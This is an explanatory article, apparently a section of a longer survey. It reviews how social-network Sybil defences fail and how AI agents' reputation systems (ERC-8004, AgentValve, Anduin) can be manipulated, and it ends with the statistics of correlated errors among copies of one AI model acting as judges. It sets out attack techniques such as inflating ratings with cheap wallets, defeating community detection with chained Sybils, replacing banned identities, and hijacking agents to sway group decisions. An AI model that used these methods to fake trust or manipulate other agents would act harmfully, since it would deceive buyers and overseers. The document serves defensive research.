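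The network's links determine a minimum number of steps. Let μ be the second-largest eigenvalue of the random walk, ignoring signs. This is a number between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 if the network has a severe bottleneck. To bring the variation distance below ε from every starting point, a walk needs at least this many steps:

μ / (2(1 − μ)) × ln(1/(2ε))

For DBLP, μ is about 0.9975, so a distance of 0.1 takes at least 320 steps. The same formula gives these minimums for some of the other networks:

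| Network | People | What a link means | Minimum steps for a distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia votes | 7,066 | One editor voted on another | 7 |
| Facebook, sample A | 1,000,000 | Online friendship | 45 |
| Enron | 33,696 | Email contact | 230 |
| DBLP | 614,981 | A paper written together | 320 |
| YouTube | 1,134,890 | Online contact | 400 |
| LiveJournal, sample B | 1,000,000 | Online friendship | 2,600 |

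Of these six, only the Wikipedia network could reach this distance within 15 steps. SybilLimit's theorem requires a much smaller distance, about one in a million for a network of a million people.

These numbers are for the worst starting point, and walks from most people converge faster. In the Facebook sample, walks from the best-placed tenth of starting points came within about 0.00001 of the stationary distribution after 100 steps. But when Mohaisen and colleagues tried every starting point in physics co-authorship networks, most walks still needed more than 15 steps.

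SybilLimit worked in its own tests partly because people with few friends had been removed. When Mohaisen and colleagues removed everyone with fewer than five co-authors from DBLP, the distance after 100 steps fell from about 0.2 to 0.03. But the network also shrank from 614,981 people to 145,497, so a site that did this would turn away about three quarters of its members. Mohaisen and colleagues also suspected that SybilLimit can work with much less mixing than its theorem requires.

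Slow mixing removes SybilLimit's guarantee for short routes, though it doesn't prove that SybilLimit fails. Longer routes would reach more honest people but also let in proportionally more Sybils.

SybilLimit's two main requirements, fast mixing and strong ties, also conflict. Mohaisen and colleagues found that networks of people who had worked together generally mixed more slowly than networks with looser ties, such as Facebook. SybilLimit needs strong ties because an attacker can fake loose ones more easily.

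### Honest people in other communities

Slow mixing usually means that people form close groups with few links between them. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) examined how this affects SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and SybilInfer, which estimates each identity's probability of being a Sybil. They varied each method's settings to turn its decisions into a ranking from most to least trusted.

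On an artificial network with two communities of 256 people, all four methods ranked the seed's community first but largely disagreed on the order within each community. Viswanath and colleagues concluded that the methods all work by finding the community around the seed.

This causes trouble when honest people belong to several communities. Viswanath and colleagues attached 256 Sybils to the artificial network through 40 randomly placed attack edges, then gradually reduced the links between the two honest communities to five. At that point the seed's community had about 20 links to the Sybils and only five to the other honest people, and all four methods distinguished honest people from Sybils little better than guessing would.

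They found the same pattern in eight real networks, including Advogato. The methods did worse on networks that divided more strongly into communities, with a correlation of −0.81.

However, these attacks were unusually well connected, with attack edges equal to 5 per cent of honest links and one Sybil for every four honest people. On Advogato, that is about 2,150 attack edges for 1,320 Sybils. SybilLimit's theorem allows several Sybils per attack edge, so it would not have excluded any of them even on a perfectly fast-mixing network. The experiment therefore shows that the rankings are fragile without refuting the theorem.

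The attacker did even better by choosing where to place the links. In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, Sybils with links close to the seed ranked above most honest people.

A seed that cannot distinguish a distant honest community from a group of Sybils must accept both or reject both. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, point out that rejecting both would make email or an online marketplace much less useful, since people use them to reach others outside their own circle.

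### Trusting only one's own community

In *SoK*, a review of these defences, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) propose a more modest goal than classifying everyone in the network. They would give each honest user a list of people to trust from that user's own community.

Their preferred method, which they call ACL after its inventors Andersen, Chung and Lang, scores people with a random walk that regularly restarts at the user. Like SybilRank, it then divides each score by the person's number of friends. Without this division, a Sybil could rise in the ranking just by having many friends.

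Alvisi and colleagues proved that this ranking works for almost every member of a community that mixes quickly and has few links to the rest of the network. The number of outside links must be small compared with the community's size divided by its mixing time. If such a community has 1,000 members, nearly all of the first 1,000 places in the ranking go to its members.

This is a strict condition. A community of 1,000 people who have 20 friends each, and which mixes in 10 steps, should have far fewer than 100 links to outsiders. More than 99 per cent of its friendships would then have to be between members. Links to other honest communities count against the limit as much as attack edges do.

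ACL did better in experiments than this condition suggests. Alvisi and colleagues took a network of 63,392 Facebook users in New Orleans and gave the attacker an exact copy of it, then had the attacker send as many friend requests as there were friendships in the original. When 5 per cent of requests were accepted, creating about 41,000 attack edges, ACL separated honest users from Sybils about as well as SybilLimit did when 1 per cent were accepted. ACL also didn't require removing people with few friends.

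Some ways of finding communities are unsafe. Viswanath, Post and colleagues reported that an ordinary community-detection algorithm did about as well as the specialised defences. The algorithm starts from the seed and repeatedly adds whichever person keeps the group most self-contained, meaning that the fewest of its members' links lead outside.

Alvisi and colleagues showed that an attacker can defeat this algorithm with two attack edges, both to the same honest person. The attacker arranges the Sybils in a line and links each to the two before it and the two after it. Once the algorithm has started along the line, each Sybil it adds has two links into the group and two out of it. The number of outside links stays the same while the group grows, so the group looks more self-contained with each addition, and the algorithm admits every Sybil.

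SybilRank can cover more than one community because the site's staff can place a seed in each. But Alvisi and colleagues warn that a seed close to an attack edge may pass much of its trust to a few Sybils, which could then reach the top of the combined ranking.

### How easily do fake accounts make honest friends?

In 2011 Boshmaf and colleagues tested this by running 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. The accounts first sent 5,053 friend requests to strangers, who accepted 976 of them, or 19 per cent. They then sent 3,517 requests to friends of the people who had accepted. These people accepted 59 per cent of the requests, because they now had friends in common with the accounts.

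The experiment produced 3,055 attack edges, about 30 for each fake account. SybilLimit accepted roughly ten Sybils per attack edge in its simulations, and at that rate these edges would admit about 30,000 Sybils. The rise from 19 to 59 per cent also shows that attack edges are not independent, because each one can make the next easier to win. SybilGuard required much closer friendships, so the experiment is better evidence about applying its method to Facebook than about the method itself.

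The same year, Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network, in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*. Using examples Renren had confirmed, they built detectors that found more than 100,000 Sybils. The later journal version uses a dataset of 650,000.

*Social Turing Tests* (2012) reports that these Sybils rarely linked to one another and instead tried to join honest communities. Alvisi and colleagues describe them as isolated accounts, each with many attack edges. A limit of ten Sybils per attack edge does not stop a Sybil that has many attack edges of its own.

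Alvisi and colleagues simulated this kind of attack on the New Orleans network. For each method, they measured the probability that a randomly chosen honest user ranks above a randomly chosen Sybil, which would be 0.5 if the ranking were random.

| Method | Probability that the honest user ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 0.49 |
| SybilLimit | 0.45 |
| SybilGuard | 0.44 |
| ACL | 0.37 |
| Ordinary community detection | 0.34 |

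Every method did worse than guessing, including the one Alvisi and colleagues recommend.

### Simple checks that push Sybils together

The Renren Sybils had many honest friends, but they had to send a lot of requests to get them. Yang and colleagues suggested reporting an account if fewer than half of its friend requests had succeeded and fewer than 1 per cent of the possible pairs of its friends were friends with each other. An account with 100 friends has 4,950 such pairs, so it would meet the second condition if fewer than 50 of those pairs were friends.

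Alvisi and colleagues report that this rule caught more than 98 per cent of the Sybils and wrongly flagged less than 0.5 per cent of honest users. On a site with 100 million honest users, however, a 0.5 per cent error rate would mean wrongly flagging 500,000 of them.

The attacker can avoid both conditions by making the Sybils befriend one another. Suppose a Sybil sends 100 requests to honest users, who accept 10. It then needs other Sybils to accept 80 more requests to raise its success rate to 50 per cent (90 out of 180), which means eight links to Sybils for every attack edge. Alvisi and colleagues derive a slightly lower requirement of seven.

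These extra links make the Sybils cluster together, which SybilLimit and ACL can handle. Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommend combining such checks with the random-walk methods. But the calculation depends on honest people refusing most requests. If they accepted 59 per cent, as in the second stage of the Facebook experiment, a Sybil would pass the success-rate check without any Sybil friends.

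### SybilRank at Tuenti

SybilRank did much better in a trial at Tuenti, a Spanish social network. Cao and colleagues reported in 2012 that about 90 per cent of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. When staff inspected accounts that other users had reported, only about 5 per cent were fake.

Part of the explanation is that many of Tuenti's Sybils did cluster together. Alvisi and colleagues say that the trial found large groups of them in regular patterns, such as stars and trees, with few links to honest users.

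The 90 per cent figure is SybilRank's precision, the share of flagged accounts that were fake. It doesn't measure what share of all Tuenti's fakes SybilRank found. Alvisi and colleagues report that some of the remaining accounts were also Sybils, but that Tuenti kept the number confidential. A fake account with many honest friends, like those on Renren, would probably have ranked too high for staff to inspect it.

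The trial therefore supports a narrower use of these methods than their designers first intended. SybilRank saved staff a lot of time by finding poorly connected fake accounts, which a person checked before the site acted. It did not give each user a reliable list of all honest users.

### Attackers who change their identities and links

The theorems describe a network at a single moment, but an attacker can replace Sybils and make new friends over time. *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2015) found that these changes can defeat SybilLimit even when the number of attack edges stays constant.

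Their attack exploits the balance condition, SybilLimit's cap on how many identities each of a verifier's routes can admit. The cap rises with the average over all the routes, and the attacker pushes that average up in four steps:

1. The attacker registers some Sybils at the ends of honest routes, within the number SybilLimit allows.
2. The verifier accepts them and adds them to its counts for those routes.
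3. The attacker deletes these Sybils and registers new ones in their places, which raises the counts again.
4. As the average rises, so does the cap, and each route that ends among the Sybils can admit more of them.

If the average rises from 100 to 1,000, for example, the cap rises from 400 to 4,000. The counts still include Sybils that no longer exist, so the attacker can keep raising the cap without having many Sybils registered at honest routes at once.

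Liu and colleagues tested this attack on a network of 46,952 Facebook users. Using ten malicious accounts with 80 attack edges in total, an attacker could keep increasing the number of accepted Sybils with each round.

An attacker can also move its links. In a simulation with 1,000 honest users, 1,000 Sybils and 100 attack edges, the attacker kept the links that SybilInfer had failed to detect and replaced the others. Over ten rounds the Sybils moved closer to the seed, and SybilInfer made more mistakes. Liu and colleagues argue that SybilRank has the same weakness. Even if the site keeps its seeds secret, the attacker can work out roughly where they are by watching which Sybils get caught.

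Replacing Sybils also makes bans ineffective. If a site bans a Sybil for spamming, the attacker can register a new one without exceeding any limit on how many Sybils can be present at once.

### Limiting what identities can do

Another response is to limit the harm Sybils can do together without trying to identify them, which Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call Sybil tolerance. Two examples are SumUp, which limits fake votes without deciding which voters are fake, and Ostra, a messaging system that puts a limited amount of credit on each friendship.

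In Ostra, a message must follow a chain of friendships that all have credit left. If the recipient marks it as unwanted, every friendship on the chain loses one unit of credit. An attacker who has 100 attack edges with three units each can send 300 unwanted messages before the credit runs out, however many Sybils they create. Credit slowly returns so that honest people do not lose contact permanently.

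This approach lets people have several accounts for good reasons, such as separating work from family life. It also deals with an attacker who replaces banned Sybils, since new accounts bring no new credit. But it depends on attack edges being scarce, and it gives attackers a way to harm honest users.

Liu and colleagues point out that unwanted messages also use up credit on the recipient's own friendships. If the recipient has 20 friends and three units of credit with each, 60 unwanted messages can cut that person off from everyone. An attacker with more attack edges than the recipient has friends can repeat this whenever the credit returns.

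### Would cheaper conversation create more attack edges?

Several researchers have suggested replacing friend lists with records of who regularly talks to whom. Viswanath, Post and colleagues cite evidence that even people who accept requests from strangers exchange messages with only a few of their friends. Someone who accepts a Sybil's request and then ignores the Sybil would no longer create an attack edge.

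The strength of this defence depends on how much it costs to keep a conversation going. In Liu and colleagues' model, an attacker with a monthly budget of R who pays E per month to maintain each relationship can have R/E attack edges. With $1,000 a month, the attacker can maintain 100 relationships at $10 each. If the cost falls to $1, the attacker can maintain 1,000, and SybilLimit would accept about ten times as many Sybils.

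Liu and colleagues listed chatbots in 2015 as one way to keep up such relationships. Language models have become much better at conversation since then, so this probably takes less effort now. The acceptance rates from Facebook and Renren date from 2011 and may underestimate what an attacker could achieve today. But chatbots only help with people who are willing to talk to a stranger at all, and Liu and colleagues assumed in their simulations that half of users never would.

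An attacker who can hold conversations with little effort gains less from doing so if friends must meet in person to exchange keys, as SybilGuard's design allows. But people have far fewer friends they would meet for this, and Mohaisen and colleagues' results suggest that a network of such friends would also mix slowly, leaving many honest users too far apart for a short random walk to connect them.

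## What happens when AI agents rate one another in open markets?

AI agents have begun to buy services from one another, such as market data or risk checks, often without a person reviewing each deal. An agent can look up how other customers rated a supplier it has never used. Under ERC-8004, an open standard for agent identity and reputation, posting a rating typically costs a few cents or less, and most reviewers share a source of funds with other reviewers. Two proposals from 2026 return to maximum flow and tie an attacker's influence to real payments. They make fake identities much less useful, but they protect poorly against an attacker who first wins honest customers.

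### How an agent registers and collects ratings

ERC-8004 went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It consists of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and keep records anyone can read. The preprint *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines its use on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

An owner registers an agent in the Identity Registry, which gives the agent a number and places a transferable token in the owner's wallet, an account controlled by a secret key. The token can link to a file that describes the agent and lists where to reach its services, but the owner may leave the link blank.

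A second contract, the Reputation Registry, collects ratings. A customer submits a number and can add two free-form tags, such as "uptime", to say what it measures. The contract rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner and operators but accepts them from any other wallet, so an owner can praise their own agent from a new one. Reviewers don't have to register, pay a deposit or show that they ever used the agent. They can attach a file with proof of payment, but the contract doesn't check it.

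The registry has no official score. To compute one, a program sends the contract a list of reviewers and tags to include, and the contract returns the average. The standard warns that including every reviewer invites Sybil attacks. The list of reviewers acts as a seed, and without a good list the average is as easy to manipulate as a count of vouches. The standard's designers expected other systems to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such systems existed yet.

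By 13 May 2026, owners had registered 173,473 agents on the three blockchains. Most were placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations. By October, the number of registered identities had passed 550,000, according to a count cited in *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

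### What an identity and a rating cost

Submitting a rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee, which had a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Reviewers do not have to register, so an attacker pays only the fee for funding each Sybil reviewer's new wallet, plus the fee for each rating. Xiong and colleagues do not give a price for registering an agent, but a similar step in AgentValve, a payment system described later in this section, would cost about 3 to 13 cents on Ethereum.

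Xiong and colleagues also give $0.0027 to $0.055 as the cost of manipulating an agent's score, and later papers repeat this figure. It is simply the price of one rating. They assumed that ratings run up to 100 and that buyers trust agents with an average of 90 or more. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings it needs to reach 90 is

n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90)

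rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one, because few agents had many ratings.

The figure is therefore an estimate of what an attack would cost, and no attacker is known to have paid it. It leaves out the cost of funding a new wallet and assumes that buyers average the ratings from all reviewers, which the standard advises against. A buyer that counted only ratings from reviewers it already knew would ignore the new rating.

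A single extreme rating can distort a plain average even when an agent has many ratings, because the contract accepts numbers far outside 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the range for each tag and using a median or trimmed average instead.

### How the study flagged Sybils

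The study covered 155,300 ratings: 3,058 on Ethereum, 29,444 on BNB Smart Chain and 122,798 on Base. All the ratings on BNB Smart Chain came from 76 reviewers. *Anduin*, a later paper, cites the study as covering fewer than 4,000 ratings in total, but that is true only of the Ethereum ratings.

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up which wallet first sent this currency to each reviewer, then traced the money back through earlier wallets. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, B and C belong to the same group. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same wallet had funded reviewers on more than one. They flagged the reviewers in these groups as Sybils and recalculated each agent's score without their ratings.

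| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with any ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Of these, agents with flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score for affected agents that kept some ratings | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

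On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged ratings leaves most agents with no score. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings were concentrated on agents that buyers might use. There, 205 of the 253 rated agents with a valid registration file and at least one service (81 per cent) had flagged ratings, compared with 4 per cent of agents whose file could not be retrieved. Removing the flagged ratings left 61 of the 205 without a score and lowered the scores of the other 144 by a median of 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues conclude that attackers on Ethereum chose to inflate the scores of the agents most likely to attract customers.

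The size of these changes is uncertain because the ratings use different scales. For instance, the tag "reachable" usually takes the value 1 for yes. Suppose an agent has a flagged rating of 100 for quality and an honest rating of 1 for being reachable. Its average is 50.5, and removing the flagged rating lowers it to 1, even though both ratings were entirely positive.

### How the flagging could be wrong

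Xiong and colleagues do not report an error rate, and they had no list of known Sybils to test the method against. Wallets can share a source of funds for innocent reasons. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay customers from a few ordinary wallets, so two strangers who bought their first coins at the same exchange could end up in the same group. The researchers exclude funding from smart contracts but describe no step that would exclude exchanges. A company that gives each user a funded wallet would cause the same problem.

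The study's payment data add to this doubt. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and the method flagged 92.6 per cent of them, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude from this that the claimed proofs are worthless, since nobody checks them. But they matched 669 of these claims to real payments, so at least 600 of the flagged ratings refer to a real payment. The reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied other people's receipts, but some may have been genuine customers.

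Real payments were rare overall. On Base, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never made the type of payment that agents there normally use, so they probably had not bought anything from the agents they rated.

The method can also miss Sybils. An attacker who withdraws money from several exchanges leaves no common source to find. In one case from the study, a person or company on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets were never used again. The main rule ignores funding from smart contracts, so it would not have linked these wallets. Xiong and colleagues found them by tracing who operated the contract.

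The behaviour of some flagged groups suggests coordination, but not always dishonesty. On BNB Smart Chain, one wallet had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings there. The group gave a score of exactly 70 in 73 per cent of those ratings. Twenty independent customers would be unlikely to do this, but an automated testing service might. The result for that blockchain therefore depends heavily on how one judges this group.

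### AgentValve: limiting the money at risk

A buyer that cannot rely on ratings can still limit how much it stands to lose. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, advise organisations to decide in advance which unknown agents their own agents may deal with and how much they may put at stake. In a preprint, Zhang and colleagues propose AgentValve, which builds a shared limit of this kind into the payment system.

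Each vouch in AgentValve's trust graph has a monetary capacity, and a payment can go through only if paths from the buyer to the supplier have enough free capacity to carry it. In the example graph, suppose D's mistaken vouch for the attacker's node M has a capacity of $10 and all other capacities are larger. If S pays $6 to one of the Sybils, the system reserves $6 of capacity on every link from S through B, D and M to that Sybil. Until S reports on the service, other payments through D to any of the attacker's 1,001 identities can total at most $4.

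What happens to the reserved capacity depends on the buyer's report:

- **Good service.** The capacity becomes free again, and the buyer gets a new direct link to the supplier with a capacity of $6.
- **Neutral, or no report by the deadline.** The capacity becomes free again.
- **Bad service.** The system permanently removes the reserved capacity.

The cut argument behind Advogato's limit applies here too. At any moment, honest agents can have no more at risk with the attacker than the total capacity of their links to the attacker's identities. All payments draw on the same capacity, whereas Levien and Aiken's metric calculated a separate flow for each target.

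Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 Sybils. The amount at risk stayed within the limit, while two simpler rules based on positive reviews would have allowed 10,000 times as much. The result follows directly from the design, so the test mainly shows that the software works as intended.

**The limit applies to the money at risk at any one moment, but total losses over time can be much larger.** If S is happy with its first $6 purchase, the new direct link raises the amount the attacker can put at risk from $10 to $16. An attacker can therefore build up capacity by providing good service and then cheat, much as the spies did in the EigenTrust simulations. If buyers don't notice bad work before the deadline, the capacity is freed and the attacker can repeat the fraud. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

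A new supplier can buy its first capacity by paying an equal, non-refundable fee. Someone who pays $10 to be trusted with $10 gains nothing by stealing it once. The capacity comes from a few agents that AgentValve trusts from the start, so it still needs a seed.

Dishonest buyers can also do damage by sending payments through honest agents' links and then reporting bad service, which destroys capacity on those links. Zhang and colleagues proved that the damage to links between honest agents is at most H − 1 times what the attackers have paid honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links in a path. With H = 6, $10 in payments could destroy up to $50 of capacity. Attackers can also tie up capacity by repeatedly making payments and not reporting on them.

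The limits also block many honest payments while the network is sparse. Zhang and colleagues built a trust graph of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. With up to four paths of at most six links each, 41 payments went through. With up to eight paths of at most ten links, 50 did. Of the 50 that still failed, 44 would have failed under any limits because the graph lacked the capacity. On denser artificial graphs, nearly all payments went through with the higher limits.

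Checking a payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum. This could be worthwhile for larger purchases, but the median payment between agents in the data used for Anduin was one cent.

### Anduin: rating suppliers by who pays them

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the payments company Circle, replaces written ratings with records of past payments. It rates a supplier for a particular buyer by looking at other customers of the suppliers that buyer already uses.

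Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4. Two other customers of that service have also paid a data supplier that the buyer has never tried. The first spent $8 at each of the two businesses, and the second spent $1 at each. Ramji and colleagues propose three ways to rate the data supplier:

- **Flow.** The rating is the maximum flow from the buyer to the data supplier through the translation service and its customers. The buyer's own $4 is the bottleneck, so the rating is 4.
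- **Sum.** Each customer gets a separate copy of the buyer's $4. The first adds 4 and the second adds 1, so the rating is 5.
- **Amplified flow.** The method multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers the two suppliers share, which is two, and lets those customers draw on the combined amount. The first customer can now carry 7 or 8 units and the second at most 1, for a total of 8.

When an attacker's Sybils pay the attacker's own supplier, the attacker loses little more than transaction fees because the money comes back. But to affect the rating, the Sybils must also spend money at the translation service, which the attacker does not get back. Ramji and colleagues proved that, under all three methods, the attacker's rating cannot exceed what the Sybils have spent at suppliers the buyer already uses, however many Sybils there are.

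### What Anduin's protection costs

Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, Ramji and colleagues collected records of 66 million payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for web services automatically. The payments came from 162,882 buyers on 16 blockchains and totalled $6.1 million.

Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June, then checked which new supplier each buyer chose in the following 30 days. The test included only 813 buyers, because most of the others made no further purchases. These buyers had an average of 381 suppliers to choose from. For the simulated attack, the researchers added a dishonest supplier with as many Sybil customers as it wanted, and calculated the least it would have to spend to reach a given place in all 813 buyers' rankings.

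| Method | Buyers whose next supplier ranked first | Attacker's cost for first place | Attacker's cost for a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of a supplier's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Count customers shared with the buyer's suppliers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Buying first place costs 23 times as much under amplified flow as under counting shared customers, a standard way to make recommendations. Accuracy falls only slightly. The share of correct first choices drops from 23.2 to 22.8 per cent, and the chance that the buyer's real choice ranks above a random alternative drops from 88.0 to 86.9 per cent. Plain flow is much less accurate because it often gives several suppliers the same top score.

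The $8,259 equals 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. The paper's summary pairs this with an accuracy of 23.6 per cent, but that accuracy comes from a different way of weighting payments, for which Ramji and colleagues did not report the cost of an attack. The attacker can also target fewer buyers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place in its ranking cost only $291.

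These costs may overstate the attacker's loss, because the Sybils receive real services for the money they spend. The accuracy test measures only whether a method predicts what buyers choose, not whether they chose well.

Anduin's proof also assumes that the attacker does not own any supplier the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has paid the supplier the attacker wants to promote. An attacker can break the first assumption by selling the buyer something useful. Suppose a buyer has spent $5 at one of the attacker's businesses. Each Sybil can then pay $5 to that business and $5 to a second one, and the attacker loses only the transaction fees, about 3.4 cents per Sybil. Under the sum and amplified flow methods, which are more accurate than plain flow, each Sybil adds 5 to the second business's rating with no limit on the total, whereas plain flow limits the total from all the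 Sybils to 5.

Anduin gives new buyers no ratings until they have paid someone, and new suppliers stay unrated until a related customer pays them. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved suppliers.

### Counting each principal once

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal, meaning the person or organisation behind one or more agents, instead of each wallet. They also recommend extending the ban on self-reviews to all wallets that appear to belong to the same owner.

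Suppose one company's 50 agents all rate a supplier 100, while two agents from other companies rate it 40 and 60. A plain average gives the supplier 98. Averaging within each company first, and then across the three companies, gives it 67.

The rule needs a reliable way to link agents to principals. Shared funding is easy to check but leads to the errors described above. Verified identities would be more reliable, but they need an issuer that gives each principal only one, as in proof of personhood. Companies are harder to count than individuals, because one person can own many.

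Reid and colleagues point out that no central body in an open environment can require every agent to have such an identity. Voluntary systems will cover only some agents. Ignoring ratings from the rest shuts out honest newcomers, while counting each of those agents separately lets Sybils back in.

Even if every agent were correctly linked to its principal, the links would not reveal an agreement between two companies to praise each other's agents. Each company would count once, as the rule intends, but neither would have given an honest opinion. The rule would also miss a principal who pays others to lend their names, as happened with Idena's accounts.

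An attacker might also take control of agents that belong to other people. Reid and colleagues count this as a form of Sybil attack, and cite research in which a few controlled agents argued confidently enough to pull the rest of a group towards the attacker's answer. In a market, each hijacked agent would have a different, honest principal, so its ratings would be counted separately. Ratings from agents that run on copies of one AI model and share its errors would also be counted separately if the agents worked for different principals.

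## How much is it worth when copies of one AI system vouch for one another?

AI companies already use models to judge the work of the same or related models. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from 1 per cent in March (The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). In its post on the figures, Anthropic said it had used its own models to make the ratings. Earlier that year, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude to estimate how successful Claude had been in users' conversations.

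These ratings may be accurate, but if the models all use the same mistaken definition of leading a project, asking more copies will not reveal the mistake. Outsiders can provide a separate check. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This does not confirm the 26 per cent, because it measures the pace of improvement rather than Claude's share of the work.

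When many copies of an AI system vouch for one another, the value of their ratings depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 1,000 copies' ratings is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ratings.

### What should count as one entity?

Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. If they vouched for one another, a trust metric could treat them as 30,000 entities, a few, or one.

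| Unit | Reason to count it as one entity | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | It has its own machine, instructions and memory of past work | A thousand copies may share every flaw |
| Set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | All its copies have the same learned abilities and blind spots | A slightly retrained model counts as a new entity |
| Model family | Related models often share training data and design | Different families can also share errors |
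| Developer | One company can change or withdraw all its models | Its models may differ greatly from one another |

The research on AI judges does not settle which unit is right, but Douceur's reasons for worrying about Sybils suggest that it depends on what the identities are for. If 1,000 copies of a model each store a file on a separate machine, the file is as safe as with 1,000 different models, because the disks fail separately. If the same copies judge whether a supplier is honest, the separate disks don't matter, and the set of weights is a better unit. A developer that wanted to favour its own products could influence all its models, so for that risk the developer is the right unit.

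Douceur's resource tests can detect whether identities run on separate machines, but not whether those machines run the same model. A thousand copies of one model on 1,000 rented machines can each solve a puzzle at the same moment, and the tests would correctly count 1,000 machines.

Linking agents to their principals does not solve this problem either, because one company can run its agents on very different models, and agents that work for different companies can run on the same model and share its blind spots.

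Shared blind spots matter even if nobody makes a fake identity. Suppose a newcomer needs vouches from three certifiers, and a forged document fools any one of them one time in ten. The document fools all three one time in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies that always reach the same verdict. For copies, Levien and Aiken's count of how many certifiers an attacker must trick overstates the difficulty, because a trick that works on one works on all of them.

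### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose that copies of a model rate a supplier out of 100, and that each rating has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance is the square of this, or 100. Suppose also that half of the variance comes from a misjudgement that all the copies share, and half from random differences between them.

Averaging 1,000 ratings from the copies reduces the random part of the error variance from 50 to 0.05 but leaves the shared part at 50, for a total of 50.05. Averaging just two equally accurate independent ratings would give almost the same variance, 100/2 = 50.

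In general, if each of n ratings has an error variance of v and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent ratings has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of ratings:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians use this formula, which is named after Leslie Kish. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so adding more copies soon stops helping.

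| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 10 copies | Effective number for 1,000 copies | Limit for any number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula assumes that all the ratings are equally reliable, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the ratings are combined in a simple average. It also leaves out any bias that is the same for every supplier. If each copy rates every supplier five points too high, the error does not change the correlation, and averaging does not remove it.

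### Majority votes need a different calculation

Many systems count yes-or-no votes instead of averaging ratings. The correlation between pairs of these votes is not enough to work out how often the majority is right.

Suppose that 1,000 copies are each right 80 per cent of the time, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. This could happen in at least two ways:

- **Occasional copying.** On half the questions, chosen at random, all the copies give the same answer, which is right 80 per cent of the time. On the other half they answer independently, so the majority is almost always right. Overall, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time.
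- **Shared blind spots.** On two thirds of the questions every copy is right. On the remaining third each copy is right only 40 per cent of the time, so the majority is almost always wrong. Overall, the majority is right 67 per cent of the time.

In the second case the vote is less accurate than a single copy. The formula gives an effective number of two in both cases, so that number doesn't show whether voting improves or reduces accuracy.

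Kohli therefore used a separate simulation for majority votes. Kohli estimated how often each judge would choose each answer, given the right answer and the question's difficulty, and then simulated the judges voting independently. The difference in accuracy between the simulated majority and the real one shows how much accuracy the panel loses because its judges make the same mistakes.

### Different models also make the same mistakes

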